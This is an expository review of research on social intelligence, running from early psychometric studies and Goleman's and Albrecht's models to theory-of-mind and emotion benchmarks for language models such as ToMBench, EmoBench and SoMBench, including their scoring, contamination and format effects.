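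(.5 × .5 × .8) + (.7 × .5) = .20 + .35 = .55.

The first term comes from the relation between the abilities, and the second from the shared format. Most of the .55 comes from both tests being written.

In a real study, the researcher has only the correlations, and a computer searches for the loadings that best reproduce them. Four tests give only six correlations, too few to estimate the model's nine unknown numbers, so researchers add more abilities and formats. They can then fit a rival model in which social and academic ability are the same. If the rival model fits clearly worse, the two abilities are distinct, even if closely related.

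### What the design showed

Jeanne Day of the University of Notre Dame and her colleagues applied this design in a series of studies. In the first, Wong, Day, Maxwell and Meara (1995) measured academic intelligence, social perception, and how effectively people behaved in a videotaped first meeting between a man and a woman. Their tests of social perception included the mental-states part of the George Washington test and Guilford's test of grouping facial expressions. After they accounted for the different methods, social perception correlated at .67 with academic intelligence and at .54 with effective behaviour in the meeting.

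People who were good at reading others on these tests tended to do better with a real person, a link most researchers had not shown. But social perception shared more of its variation with academic intelligence (about 45%) than with the behaviour it was supposed to support (about 29%). Test format can't easily explain that, because the model had already separated out its effect.

In a second study, Wong and colleagues separated social knowledge and social insight from academic intelligence, but not social perception from social insight. Jones and Day (1997) measured flexibility by asking people to list as many interpretations of ambiguous social scenes as they could. They could distinguish this flexibility from academic problem-solving but couldn't distinguish social knowledge from it.

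The two results on social knowledge seem to conflict because the studies used different tasks. Wong and colleagues tested it partly by having people spot mistakes of etiquette in drawings. Jones and Day used Guilford's facial-expression test, which Wong and colleagues had used to measure social *perception*. Researchers can therefore agree on whether social knowledge is separate from academic ability and still mean different things by "social knowledge".

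Across the studies by Day's group, social abilities correlated with one another at .30 to .63 and with academic abilities at .13 to .79. The overlap between these ranges seems to count against Thorndike's view, but Kang and colleagues report that the factor models gave it more support. Of four models that merged a social ability with an academic one, only the one in Jones and Day's study fitted the data, and no model that combined all the social and academic abilities into one factor fitted.

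Research on ordinary intelligence distinguishes *fluid* intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems, from *crystallised* intelligence, what people have learned. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2000) measured both kinds for social and academic matters, with social inference as the fluid social ability and social knowledge as the crystallised one. They could tell all four abilities apart. They also asked whether the two social abilities reflected a broader social intelligence, and whether this was related to a broader academic intelligence. The estimated correlation between the two broad factors was .37, but a model that set it to zero fitted the data about as well.

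If the true correlation is zero, the social ability might not count as "intelligence". Frederiksen's results raised the same doubt. The broad social factor was also rather weak. Its loadings of .37 to .50 imply that social inference and social knowledge correlated at only about .14 to .25. By the same calculation, the academic abilities correlated only slightly more strongly, at about .27 to .36.

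Weis and Süß used the design in *Reviving the search for social intelligence* (2007), with written, pictorial and video tests of social understanding, memory and knowledge. They tested 118 high school and first-year psychology students, 80 of them women. The three social abilities formed distinct factors, and their correlations with academic intelligence were generally low. Social memory was the exception, which isn't surprising, because remembering social information is still a memory task. Even after the researchers removed what social memory shared with academic intelligence, the social memory tests still correlated with one another.

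The sample was small for a model of this kind and consisted mostly of young women in education. In an earlier trial of the same three-part model, Weis and Süß had also found that people's test performance didn't match what they reported about their own social skills. Personality traits such as extraversion and agreeableness largely explained those self-reports.

### The Magdeburg test

Weis, Seidel and Süß, working at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, thought earlier tests had relied too much on artificial material, so they built a new one from recordings of real people. In *Theory and Measurement of Social Intelligence as a Cognitive Performance Construct* (2008), Weis thanks her friends and family for letting the team film, record and photograph their lives.

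The part on social understanding follows eight people through a series of scenes. A test-taker might read something one of them wrote, listen to her talking, look at photographs of her and watch her on video. After each scene, the test-taker rates what she was feeling and thinking and how she related to the other people there. After the last scene, he rates her personality. The score depends on how closely his ratings match her own, a method known as target scoring.

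For *social memory*, people read, hear or watch extracts from social situations and answer questions about the details. For *social perception*, they press a key as soon as they notice something specified in advance, such as a disagreement or two people making eye contact, and the computer records how long they take. Testing each of the three abilities with written language, spoken language, pictures and video gives twelve combinations, so the researchers could check whether the medium affected the results.

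Weis tested 126 university students and then a more varied group of adults aged 23 to 40. Social understanding had almost no relation to academic reasoning, with correlations of .00 among the students and .14 among the adults. The internal consistency of the understanding tasks was between .75 and .85 in the second study, so the low correlations weren't because the scores were mostly noise. Social memory was much more closely related to academic memory, with correlations of .42 and .67. Social understanding and social memory correlated only modestly with each other, at .35 and .20.

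The published account, *New Findings About Social Intelligence* (2013), reports similar conclusions from 22 tasks and samples of 127 and 190 people. Social understanding was separate from academic intelligence, but the memory and perception tasks were not. None of the tasks was systematically related to personality. The researchers found no general social intelligence common to the tasks, and the social perception tasks didn't form a factor of their own.

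This is some of the best evidence that understanding people isn't just academic ability. It's weaker evidence that the test measures social intelligence, because scores also need to agree with another social measure. Weis compared them with a measure of nonverbal sensitivity and found no agreement. People might score consistently well on the understanding tasks for an unrelated reason. For example, they might avoid the ends of a seven-point rating scale, which would keep their answers from being very far off.

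Other tests that avoid written questions have had similar problems. Davies, Stankov and Roberts (1998) found a correlation of −.09 between a video test of interpreting social scenes and a test of recognising emotions in faces, although the two tests sound related from their descriptions. The video test's low reliability may partly explain this, since Seidel gives an internal consistency of only .38 for it.

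The 2019 review *Social Intelligence* still treats the dispute between Thorndike and Wechsler as open. It adds that the answer matters to clinicians, who need to assess social intelligence when they assess intellectual disability and autism.

### Landy's criticism and O'Sullivan's reply

Frank Landy, an industrial psychologist, thought much of this work was wasted effort. In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, he described the research from 1920 to the early 1960s as "a largely mindless empirical search" for anything that correlated with the George Washington test, which he considered popular but ill-conceived. By 1960, he wrote, most serious experts on testing had dismissed it. Weis reports that in 2006 Landy called the search for social intelligence long, frustrating and fruitless.

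Landy made an exception for Guilford's group, whose work he found promising. During a talk in 2005, he wondered aloud why "that woman", Maureen O'Sullivan, had given it up. O'Sullivan was in the audience, and when he asked her, she said she had "a life to get on with".

In her longer answer, she said the research had come too early. In the 1970s, computer programs could handle about 30 variables at a time, fewer than the 47 tests she had given her students. Videotaping was clumsy and expensive, and good reproductions of photographs were also expensive. Psychologists were interested in behaviour they could observe, not in hidden abilities. She also disputed that she had stopped. She and her colleagues had gone on to test more than 14,000 people in search of the few who are exceptionally good at detecting lies.

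O'Sullivan's account explains why her project stalled, but it is a weaker answer to Landy's larger complaint. The Magdeburg team had cheap video, real people and modern statistics, but still found no general social ability and little agreement with other tests. Even so, "fruitless" is too harsh for the period after Guilford. Researchers learned that social intelligence probably isn't one thing, that some parts of it can be separated from academic ability, and that a careless choice of test format can produce almost any result.

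### Why written tests are the hardest to separate

Written tests have the worst record of separating social intelligence from academic ability. The George Washington test and Keating's three tests overlapped heavily with academic ability. The clearest separations came from rated interviews and questionnaires, though these have other problems. Picture tests fall in between. Barnes and Sternberg (1989) showed people photographs and asked which couples were real and which were strangers posing. Scores agreed with people's reports of their social competence and had no significant correlation with academic intelligence. But an earlier study by Sternberg and Smith (1985) was less successful, as was Riggio's study of Guilford's pictures.

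Schneider, Ackerman and Kanfer (1996) suggested an explanation, arguing that a social task overlaps more with academic intelligence when the material is new to people, the material conflicts with what they expect, and the task is highly structured. Weis and Süß think that written social tests tend to have all three features. In a written test, the reader learns about Jamie's tone and his shrug one after another and has to put the scene together before choosing among four options, much as in a reading comprehension test.

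If this is right, the problem is the whole task, not only its use of written material. The Magdeburg test also included written material, but people got to know someone over several scenes and rated that person's feelings instead of looking for the most logical answer.

Another explanation, from Seidel, is that some of the overlap is real. People learn to speak by dealing with others, and they deal with others largely by speaking, so being good with words may help someone understand people. If so, a social test that excludes verbal ability entirely could miss part of social intelligence. Written tests alone can't show how much of the overlap is real and how much comes from the format, and this also applies to language models tested only on text.

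## Goleman's social awareness and social facility

In his 2006 book *Social Intelligence*, the psychologist and science journalist Daniel Goleman argued that psychologists had concentrated on reasoning about people and neglected the quick, wordless side of dealing with them. His two categories, social awareness (reading people) and social facility (acting on what one reads), therefore both include quick, wordless skills as well as deliberate ones.

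*Social Intelligence* grew out of Goleman's earlier model of emotional intelligence, which had four domains: self-awareness, self-management, awareness of others, and relationship management. The book develops the last two, and in Six Seconds' *The Neural Power of Leadership* (2020) Goleman calls social intelligence "the interpersonal part of emotional intelligence". Salovey and Mayer instead treated emotional intelligence as part of social intelligence, so similar tests can go by either name.

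### The eight components

According to SuperSummary's study guide, Goleman's chapter "What Is Social Intelligence?" starts with a 12-year-old boy on his way to a soccer field. When a classmate taunts him, the boy stays calm, deflects the taunt and compliments the bully on his soccer. The surprised bully offers to teach him some plays. Within seconds, the boy had to read the bully, control his own feelings and find the right thing to say.

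Goleman splits such skills into eight components, which Goleman (2017) defines briefly in an article for managers. Four of them make up social awareness:

- *Primal empathy* is sensing emotions that people show without words. Alex hears Jamie's voice go flat before Jamie has mentioned his job.
- *Attunement* is listening with full attention. Alex lets Jamie finish and doesn't spend the time preparing his own reply.
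- *Empathic accuracy* is understanding correctly what someone thinks, feels and intends. Alex works out that Jamie is doubting his own choices and isn't jealous.
- *Social cognition* is knowing how the social world works. *How Social Awareness Work* (2007), a summary of the book, gives the example of knowing how to behave in restaurants and museums.

The other four make up social facility:

- *Synchrony* is interacting smoothly without words. In a film of two close friends talking, played with the sound off, their bodies seem to move together as though someone had choreographed them.
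- *Self-presentation* is making the impression one wants to make, which can mean hiding a feeling. Alex keeps his delight about the funding out of his face.
- *Influence* is shaping how an encounter turns out. Alex steers Jamie from complaining about his hours to thinking about what he could change.
- *Concern* is caring about other people's needs and acting on them, for instance by holding a door for someone whose arms are full of packages.

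People can influence others without persuasive words. UWW-ADR's *Notes on Goleman, Social Intelligence* retells a case from early in the Iraq war, when an American platoon outside a mosque was surrounded by an angry crowd that feared the soldiers had come to arrest their cleric. The commander ordered his men to point their rifles at the ground, kneel, smile and back away slowly, and most of the crowd smiled back.

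The effect of self-presentation depends partly on who is presenting. According to UWW-ADR's *Notes on Social Intelligence*, workplaces often treat crying and anger as taboo, but anger from the boss may not seem out of place. Graders may therefore score the same outburst differently depending on whether it comes from a manager or a trainee.

### The low road and the high road

Goleman explains the neglected half of social intelligence with a theory about the brain. His *low road* is circuitry that works automatically, very fast and outside awareness. Much of it runs through the amygdala, a brain area that reacts to threats. The *high road* runs through the prefrontal cortex and works step by step, with deliberate effort. It is slower but more accurate. In the first chapter of *Social Intelligence*, he gives the example that people sense sarcasm through the low road and search for a clever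 reply through the high road.

Two studies in that chapter illustrate what he means. In the first, a man known as Patient X had lost the use of his visual cortex after two strokes. He couldn't tell a circle from a square or a man's face from a woman's, but when researchers showed him angry and happy faces, he guessed the emotions correctly far more often than chance. Brain scans suggested that signals were reaching his amygdala by another route. In the second, students in Würzburg listened to a dry passage of David Hume's philosophy, read in a very slightly happy or sad voice. Their moods shifted to match the voice without their noticing. When the students also had to put metal pins into holes in a board, they understood less of Hume, but the voice affected their moods just as much.

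These findings support the idea that people can pick up emotions without thinking about them. They don't show that some people are consistently better at it than others, which is what a test of ability needs. *The Power of Two*, an Association for Psychological Science column about the book, takes the brain research as evidence that social intelligence is separate from IQ. That doesn't follow, because only test scores can show whether two abilities vary separately between people. Sight and hearing, for example, use different parts of the brain, yet in a group of adults of all ages, people who score low on one will tend to score low on the other, because both decline with age.

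The eight components are also hard to sort by road. SuperSummary's guide puts primal empathy and synchrony on the low road, social cognition and self-presentation on the high road, and empathic accuracy and influence on both. It describes attunement and concern only as needing sustained attention. UWW-ADR's summary of the whole book puts self-presentation on both roads. This seems more plausible, since Alex may choose his words carefully while his face gives him away. UWW-ADR's notes treat concern as a low-road essential that the high road makes more powerful.

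Goleman complained that earlier work dealt almost entirely with the high road. According to UWW-ADR, he thought this focus valued "a calculating intellect" over a warm heart and missed primal empathy, synchrony and concern. The complaint fits the George Washington test, which was mostly reading, but it is too broad for later work. Guilford's group used photographs and recorded voices in the 1960s, and Ford and Tisak had judges rate people's gestures in 1983. Goleman could answer that choosing a drawn face to match a voice is still a deliberate act. The Magdeburg team's timed perception tasks, whose scores weren't distinct from academic intelligence, came closer to testing speed. But participants knew which cue to look for, so even these tasks weren't a pure test of the low road.

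### The argument for two parts

Goleman's reason for dividing social intelligence in two can be set out in three steps:

1. Reading other people well doesn't guarantee acting well towards them.
2. Acting well towards them requires reading them.
3. So awareness and facility are distinct, and facility builds on awareness.

Alex's speech about the courage of founders makes the first premise easy to accept. But a failure like his is evidence of a second *ability* only if he lacked the skill, not if he was tired or didn't care.

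Politeness by rote is a harder case for the second premise. A hotel receptionist who has learned to smile, use the guest's name and wish everyone a pleasant stay will handle most arrivals well without paying attention to them. Goleman's own book has a more extreme case. He once dialled a wrong number while travelling and heard a recorded message in such a friendly voice that it gave him a small lift, even though the recording had no awareness of him.

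A defender of Goleman's premise that social facility builds on social awareness can say that someone used that awareness earlier. Whoever recorded a phone message had some idea of how callers feel, and rules of politeness reflect what many people have learned about not giving offence. A receptionist's routine also fails when a guest arrives in tears, so the premise holds better for difficult encounters than for easy ones, as does the claim that theory of mind is a prerequisite for social engagement.

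Taken strictly, the second premise also implies that nobody should score low on awareness and high on facility. The receptionist would show this combination in easy scenes but shouldn't in hard ones. A later section looks at whether language models can be strong in one part and weak in the other.

Even if both premises hold, the boundary between social awareness and social facility is blurred. Synchrony belongs to facility, but *How Social Awareness Work* describes it as both reading and responding to nonverbal cues. UWW-ADR's notes on synchrony also discuss *dyssemia*, which is a difficulty in reading nonverbal signs. Goleman lists attunement under awareness, but listening closely is an action, and Jamie will notice whether Alex is doing it.

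In conversation, people often come to understand a situation by responding to it, so awareness doesn't always come first. Galaterou and Antoniou (2016), in a Greek conference paper on Goleman's and Albrecht's models, write that a person first understands the situation and then responds to it. But if Alex isn't sure whether Jamie wants advice, he can ask, and Goleman recommends asking about anything one hasn't grasped. A test that scores awareness before the conversation begins will miss this skill.

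### Why concern is on the list

Concern differs from the other seven components because caring about someone is a motive rather than an ability. According to the Association for Psychological Science's column, concern is included because it "rules out clever grifters and evil social geniuses". Thorndike's word "wisely" had left open whether such people count as socially intelligent, and including concern excludes them by definition.

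Critics can object that counting concern as part of social intelligence mixes character with competence, so a low score may reflect either. Concern also resembles a motive. According to UWW-ADR's notes, people in medicine and social work thrive when their concern is strong and burn out as it fades. A nurse at the end of a long month may care less than she did at the start, but she can still see what a patient needs just as well.

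Goleman partly answers this by defining concern as acting on people's needs, not only caring about them. Helping takes skill, since Alex may care a great deal about Jamie and still help badly, for example by emailing Jamie's boss to complain about the weekend work. But that skill consists largely of empathic accuracy, social cognition and influence, which are already on Goleman's list, so concern mainly adds the motive.

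Whether callous people lack an ability or don't use it is a separate question. In the book's chapter on narcissists, manipulators and psychopaths, which SuperSummary's guide also covers, a serial killer explains in prison that he had to turn off the part of himself that felt pity. Someone who can turn pity off presumably has it, and might do well on a test that measured his best effort. UWW-ADR's summary, by contrast, says that Machiavellians, people who treat others purely as means, lack the ability to feel with others. Penguin Random House, the publisher, advertises the book's account of the "dark side" of social intelligence, a phrase that makes little sense if social intelligence includes concern.

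Adding concern to a test may not exclude manipulators. Suppose a tester marks each of the eight components out of 10 and takes the average. A manipulator with full marks on seven components and zero for concern gets 70 ÷ 8 = 8.75, which is higher than the average of a decent person who gets 8 on every component. To keep manipulators out, the tester would have to set a minimum mark for concern or report it separately.

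### How much authority the scheme has

Goleman's scheme is a synthesis for general readers, and its eight components were not derived from test scores. Fox and Maloney (2007), in *Seeing Double*, a review for psychologists, thought Goleman's book was accessible but found that its anecdotes illustrated relatively well-known ideas.

Goleman's model of emotional intelligence had somewhat more evidence behind it than his eight components of social intelligence. In an account published by the EI Consortium, he describes how he and his colleagues gave a questionnaire to nearly 600 people and, after analysing the answers, cut 25 competencies to 20 and five domains to four. A questionnaire is a weak measure of ability, but they did at least revise the model in response to the data. A comparable study of the eight components would test all of them in the same people, by more than one method, and check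 whether the scores fall into two groups of four.

Even primal empathy may not be a single ability. *Social Intelligence and Nonverbal Communication* reports that scores on the test of real and posed couples are relatively independent of scores on a test of identifying which of two people is the supervisor, though both tests involve reading nonverbal signals. Goleman might not object, since he told the Financial Times, in Knight's *Daniel Goleman* (2007), that social intelligence is "a composite of many abilities" and that people can be good at some and not others. But in that case, a single total score would leave out most of what a user would want to know.

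### Albrecht's alternative

Test developers also cite Karl Albrecht, a management consultant whose own book called *Social Intelligence* came out in 2006. He defines social intelligence as getting along well with others and getting them "to cooperate with you", as *The Handbook of Knowledge-Based Coaching* quotes him. This is Moss and Hunt's old definition with cooperation added. His model, S.P.A.C.E., has five dimensions:

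- *Situational awareness*: reading a situation and the people in it, and behaving accordingly.
- *Presence*: the impression that a person's voice, face and bearing make on others.
- *Authenticity*: being honest with others and true to oneself.
- *Clarity*: expressing ideas so that others understand them.
- *Empathy*: understanding what others feel and connecting with them.

Albrecht combines reading people and acting on what one reads in his first dimension. He is more specific than Goleman about what to read. Galaterou and Antoniou explain that Albrecht divides a situation into its physical space, the norms, moods and motives of the people there, and the language they use. In the café, Alex would notice that strangers at the next table can hear them, that Jamie is worn out, and that Jamie says "the company" where he used to say "we".

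Albrecht's model includes character in the form of honesty. The contents list at Schweitzer Online shows that his chapter on authenticity covers faked sincerity, narcissism and manipulation. Requiring honesty rules out different people than requiring concern does. If Alex falsely tells Jamie that he envies Jamie's steady salary, he shows concern without authenticity. If he bluntly tells Jamie that he should have left three years ago, he may be authentic without showing much concern.

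Gordon Smith, who applies Albrecht's model to the running of institutions, saw little difference between clarity and authenticity and wondered whether clarity was included only to supply the C in the acronym. Albrecht judges behaviour by how it makes others feel. "Toxic" behaviour leaves them feeling inadequate, angry or guilty, and "nourishing" behaviour leaves them feeling capable and valued. A flatterer or a sycophantic chatbot would do well by that standard. According to slides from New Bulgarian University, Albrecht blames toxic behaviour mainly on people's failure to notice their effect on others. That may explain a self-absorbed colleague's behaviour, but not that of a manipulator, who knows how he affects others.

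### What a text-only test can reach

Goleman built his scheme around people who meet face to face, and the low road deals largely in faces, voices and posture. A language model that takes a written test gets none of these directly. The eight components suffer from this to very different degrees:

| Component | Road | Within reach of a text-only test |
|---|---|---|
| Primal empathy | Low | Only descriptions of the signals |
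| Attunement | Unclear | Signs of it in a conversation |
| Empathic accuracy | Both | Most of it |
| Social cognition | High | Nearly all of it |
| Synchrony | Low | None of it |
| Self-presentation | High or both | The choice of words |
| Influence | Both | Influence through words, if someone replies |
| Concern | Both | Helpful acts, but not the motive |

Written tests capture social cognition most fully, because people can state most social rules in words. They also capture empathic accuracy fairly well, since a story can supply what Alex knows about Jamie's past and leave the model to infer what he feels now.

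Testing primal empathy in text has the same problem as Jamie's shrug, because whoever describes a signal has already picked it out for the model. Written messages do carry some emotional signals. If Jamie usually sends long, cheerful messages and today replies "fine", a model can notice the change without anyone pointing it out, but the signal is still in words. Galaterou and Antoniou, citing Wawra, add that some cultures rely more on nonverbal communication, so a text-only test probably misses more when its scenes come from those cultures.

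A language model that only exchanges text can't show synchrony, because Goleman's component concerns how people coordinate their body movements in time. A test can ask what Alex should do when Jamie leans forward, but a correct answer shows social cognition, not synchrony. Two people typing to each other can match the length and tone of their messages, which is perhaps loosely related to synchrony.

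Testing attunement, self-presentation and influence requires a conversation. A tester can check whether a model returns to something the user mentioned five turns ago. Doing so suggests attention, though a model may retrieve the remark without responding to what mattered about it. A model can present itself only through its wording, because it has no facial expressions to control. Influence requires a partner who can change their mind, so a test that stops after one reply can't measure it.

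Concern involves both helping people and caring about them. A chatbot can help through text alone, for example by writing a good letter to a user's landlord, but the text can't show whether anything like caring lies behind the help. Xu and colleagues drew on both Goleman and Albrecht and kept five abilities for their multiple-choice test. They define concern as identifying others' needs and acting to meet them, which leaves out the motive.

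How much the skills missing from written tests matter depends on what the model will do. A model that answers customers by text doesn't need to nod at the right moment, but one that answers a crisis line by voice needs to hear when a caller is close to tears, even if she says she is all right. A high score on a written test is no evidence that it can do this.

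## Testing social awareness in language models

A question about what a character feels is hard to mark because readers can defend more than one answer. Developers of social awareness tests usually avoid this problem by writing stories in which the answer follows from what a character has seen or heard, or from common knowledge about people.

### Four kinds of question

In a *false-belief* story, a character has out-of-date information. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from ToMi, a 2019 test. Jackson and Chloe are in a hall, and a pair of boots is in the bathtub. Jackson leaves, and Chloe moves the boots to the pantry. Where does Chloe think Jackson will look for them? The answer is the bathtub, because he left before she moved them. Other questions check whether the model can identify where the boots were at first and where they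 are now. Such stories are based on the Sally–Anne test of 1985, in which Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is out of the room.

A *faux pas* is a remark that turns out badly because the speaker didn't know something. In one story, Jeff finishes a job interview and sits on a couch in the lobby. Sarah, who interviewed him, walks out telling her colleague that Jeff could have asked for much more money. The tester asks whether anyone said something they shouldn't have, what it was, who had the interview, and whether Sarah knew that Jeff was on the couch. She didn't, so her remark was a faux pas rather than a deliberate insult.

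*Social commonsense* questions depend on what people usually do and feel. In an example from *SocialIQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019), Tracy accidentally presses up against Austin in a small elevator. The model has to say whether she did this to get very close to him, to squeeze into the elevator (the right answer), or to flirt. Logic alone can't prove the answer, so Sap and colleagues counted the majority's choice as correct and threw out questions that had no majority.

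In an *emotion-cause* question, the model chooses what a person feels and then chooses the cause. In an example from *EmoBench* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a teacher uses F as his highest mark because, he says, it stands for "full", and a student gets an F in a hard test. The options for the student's feeling are disappointment, nervousness, pride and sadness. The right answer is pride, but the models of the time generally chose disappointment and explained that the student had failed.

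### How the tests developed

Sap and colleagues wanted enough questions to train models as well as test them, so they paid crowd workers to write tens of thousands. The workers started from short events in ATOMIC, a database of everyday causes and effects. *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (2022) explains that the questions cover nine kinds of inference, six about the main character and three about other people in the scene.

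Software generated the stories in ToMi. In Shapira and colleagues' comparison, GPT-3.5 was the OpenAI model that did best on ToMi. It got about 70% of all questions right but only 46% of those about false beliefs. A model can therefore get a respectable total score while failing the false-belief questions, which are the point of the test.

Psychologists had long tested people with ten faux pas stories. FauxPas-EAI, a version for language models, has 44 stories, and in half of them nobody says anything wrong. GPT-4 scored 27%, which is worse than a program that always gives the most common answer.

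In *ToMBench*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) brought many such tasks together. They wrote all the questions themselves in Chinese and then translated them into English. Eight tasks from psychology, including false belief, faux pas, hints and persuasion, cover 19 of the 31 abilities tested, and extra questions cover the rest. The best version of GPT-4 trailed a group of graduate students by ten percentage points overall but beat them on false-belief stories. Chen and colleagues think it did better on these stories because they follow a template and models have seen many like them.

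GPT-4 did far worse on a rarer type of question, which requires knowing that nobody can imitate something they have never heard of. For example, a robot on a space station without plants sways and bends, and the model has to say what the robot might be imitating. A model that relies on word associations will choose sunflowers in the wind. The students got 93% of these questions right, while two versions of GPT-4 got 27% and 3% of the English ones right.

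Chen and colleagues also scored the test more strictly, counting a story as correct only if every answer about it was right. The gap between the students and the best model grew from 10.1 to 16.2 points, which they take as a sign that models don't fully understand the scenes. But the stricter scoring could widen the gap this much by itself. If each story had two questions and the answers were independent, scores of 85.4% and 75.3% would become .854² = 73% and .753² = 57%, a gap of 16 points.

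EmoBench came out in the same month as ToMBench. Half of its questions test whether a model understands emotions, and a model gets credit for these only if it picks both the right feeling and the right cause. GPT-4 had the most trouble when people in a scene knew different things. In one scene, Susan finally receives a job offer, and her mother finds her crying just afterward. Models said the mother felt delight, although she hadn't yet heard the news.

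*ZenGen* (2026), a report by a team that trains models in social reasoning, includes July 2026 scores on ToMBench and EmoBench. The table combines these with earlier results.

| Test | Size and format | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 37,588 questions, three options | 84–87% | BERT-large 64.5% (2019), GPT-4 79% (2023) |
| ToMi | Over 1,000 generated stories | – | GPT-3.5 about 70% (2023) |
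| FauxPas-EAI | 44 stories, four questions each | – | GPT-4 27% (2023) |
| ToMBench | 2,860 questions, mostly four options or yes/no | 85.4% (20 students) | GPT-4 75.3% (2024), GPT-5.5 84.6% (2026) |
| EmoBench | 400 multiple-choice questions | Above GPT-4 on average (48 people) | GPT-4 60% on understanding, 76% on application (2024); GPT-5.5 74%, ZenGen-27B 80% (2026) |

On ToMBench, the best models have roughly caught up with the students. The models may also be closer to the maximum than 85% suggests, because some answers in the key are wrong. *AwarenessBench* (2026), which borrows ToMBench questions, leaves out those with incorrect or ambiguous answers. On a newer test from *NICE* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), five leading models averaged 75.1% at ranking replies from best to worst, compared with 70.4% for 14 people.

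The EmoBench figures are harder to compare across years because the ZenGen team marked the feeling and the cause as separate questions, which is more lenient than requiring both to be right. A model that gets each right 80% of the time, independently, gets both right only 64% of the time.

### Small changes to familiar stories

Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that recent language models solved false-belief tests, and suggested that theory of mind had emerged in them without anyone intending it. Tomer Ullman replied that trivial changes to the stories in the tests made the models fail. Shapira and colleagues suspected that the models were passing in a similar way to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up hints from his owner.

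Shapira and colleagues wrote several variations on Kosinski's stories. In the original stories, someone moves an object while its owner is away, and GPT-4 said where the owner would look with 97.5% accuracy. Its accuracy was 83.3% when a trusted person told the owner about the move. It was zero when the containers were transparent, so the owner could see the object, and when the object was *on* a container instead of in it. An older OpenAI model did worse than GPT-4 on the original stories but scored 67% and 71% on these last two variations.

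The researchers found similar declines with stories about misleading labels. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often answered that the character believed the label, even if she couldn't read it or had written it herself. Shapira and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may lead them to treat every detail as important. Writers also rarely mention beliefs that are obviously true, so models may have learned to predict false ones.

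There were only 73 questions about moved objects, divided among several variations, so each score of zero is based on a small number of stories. But GPT-4 gave similar answers when the researchers ran the questions again, so the zeros are unlikely to be due to chance.

The argument from these failures goes as follows:

1. A model that works out beliefs from what characters see and hear will change its answer when they see or hear something different.
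2. GPT-4 didn't change its answer when the containers became transparent.
3. So GPT-4 wasn't working out beliefs in this way, and its success with the original stories came from recognising a familiar pattern.

One reply is that the first premise would count against people too. People who reason well can still overlook a word, especially in a story they think they know. Many people say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although the ark was Noah's. Shapira and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both hold that failing even one theory-of-mind task shows that a general ability is missing. By that rule, the graduate students lack it too, since they missed 13% of the false-belief questions in ToMBench.

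The rule is too strict, but the reply doesn't explain GPT-4's results, because GPT-4 missed the transparent box every time, while careless readers miss it only some of the time. It would still help to know how people do on the same altered stories, since Shapira and colleagues report results only for models.

The conclusion also goes a little too far. When someone told the owner about the move, the right answer changed, and GPT-4 usually changed its answer too. A model that only matched patterns should have failed there as well. It seems more likely that GPT-4 was better at tracking what characters heard than what they could see, and that its 97.5% score was too high an estimate of how well it tracked beliefs in general.

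Later models do better on standard questions, as the ToMBench scores show, but those questions aren't designed to catch a model that relies on the usual version of a story. Questions about nested beliefs, such as what Anna thinks Ben thinks Carla knows, are harder. On HiToM, which tests up to four levels of belief, GPT-5.5 scored 78% in *ZenGen*'s comparison. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, fell from 83% at the first level to 44% at the fourth. None of these tests used the transparent-box stories with a current model, so the results don't show whether that weakness remains.

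### SoMBench and the effect of format

The ZenGen team's own test, SoMBench, comes closer to answering this, because about half of its 3,481 questions are altered versions of others. For many of these, the team kept the question and its options fixed and had a model rewrite the story so that a different option became correct. A model that repeats the original story's answer will then be wrong. The team produced 15 to 20 rewrites of each story and favoured the ones models got wrong. Students with a background in psychology then answered the questions without seeing the answer key, to find any that were unclear.

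The test has 71 task types: 30 on mental states, 27 on strategic interaction and 14 on social norms. For each type, the developers specified the ability they wanted to test, the evidence that the story must contain, a tempting wrong answer, and what choosing it would reveal. In questions about hints, for example, the tempting answer is based on a literal reading of a remark.

Of the 20 models tested, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest with 72.1%, followed by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 with about 69%. Qwen3-8B came last with 42.7%. Scores were especially low for detecting inconsistent beliefs (41% on average) and predicting how a conflict would escalate (44%). Stronger models have come out since July 2026, so the best current score is probably higher.

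These results suggest that altered stories can still mislead good models, but they don't show how often this happens outside the test. A test that favours questions models get wrong will produce low scores even if such questions are rare in ordinary scenes. The ranking also includes no human scores, so it can't show whether 72% is low compared with how people would do.

Much of the difficulty seems to come from the answer format. Models averaged 94.5% when they had to choose one option, but 55.6% when they had to select every correct option and got no credit if they made a mistake. A model that independently judges each of four options correctly 86% of the time gets the whole question right only .86⁴ = 55% of the time. The averages for mental states, strategic interaction and norms were within four points of each other, so the format affected scores more than the ability being tested did.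 Campbell and Fiske warned about this kind of method variance.

The exact averages need some caution because *ZenGen*'s figures for the four formats together imply an overall mean of about 69%, but only three of the 20 models scored that high. The figures must come from a different set of models or a different way of scoring, though a gap of nearly 40 points between two formats is still too large to ignore.

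### Questions that go beyond awareness

Some of these tests also include questions about what someone should do. SoMBench has tasks on negotiation and bargaining, and its open-ended questions can require a strategy for handling a situation. In the "application" half of EmoBench, models choose the best action or reply. In one question, Peter's best friend jokes that Peter is the reason their group keeps losing at video games. Models typically chose an earnest apology with a promise to improve, while Sabour and colleagues preferred replying with a light joke.

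ToMBench has a smaller set of such questions. In one, a child wants to persuade a parent to take her to the amusement park. The graduate students agreed with the answer key on only 70% of the persuasion questions, their lowest score on any of the eight tasks. This may be because a story can show what someone believes more clearly than it can show the best way to persuade her.

A total score that includes these questions measures more than social awareness. It still doesn't measure social facility, because no one responds to the model's answers.

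### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model's training data may include the test used to evaluate it. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for an example of a Sally–Anne test, both produced something very close to the original, so the researchers wrote ToMBench from scratch. But they then released the questions, and the training data of models trained since 2024 may include them. GPT-5.5's near-human score on ToMBench is therefore weaker evidence than it would have been when the test was new. *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists such contamination among the common problems in testing AI for awareness.

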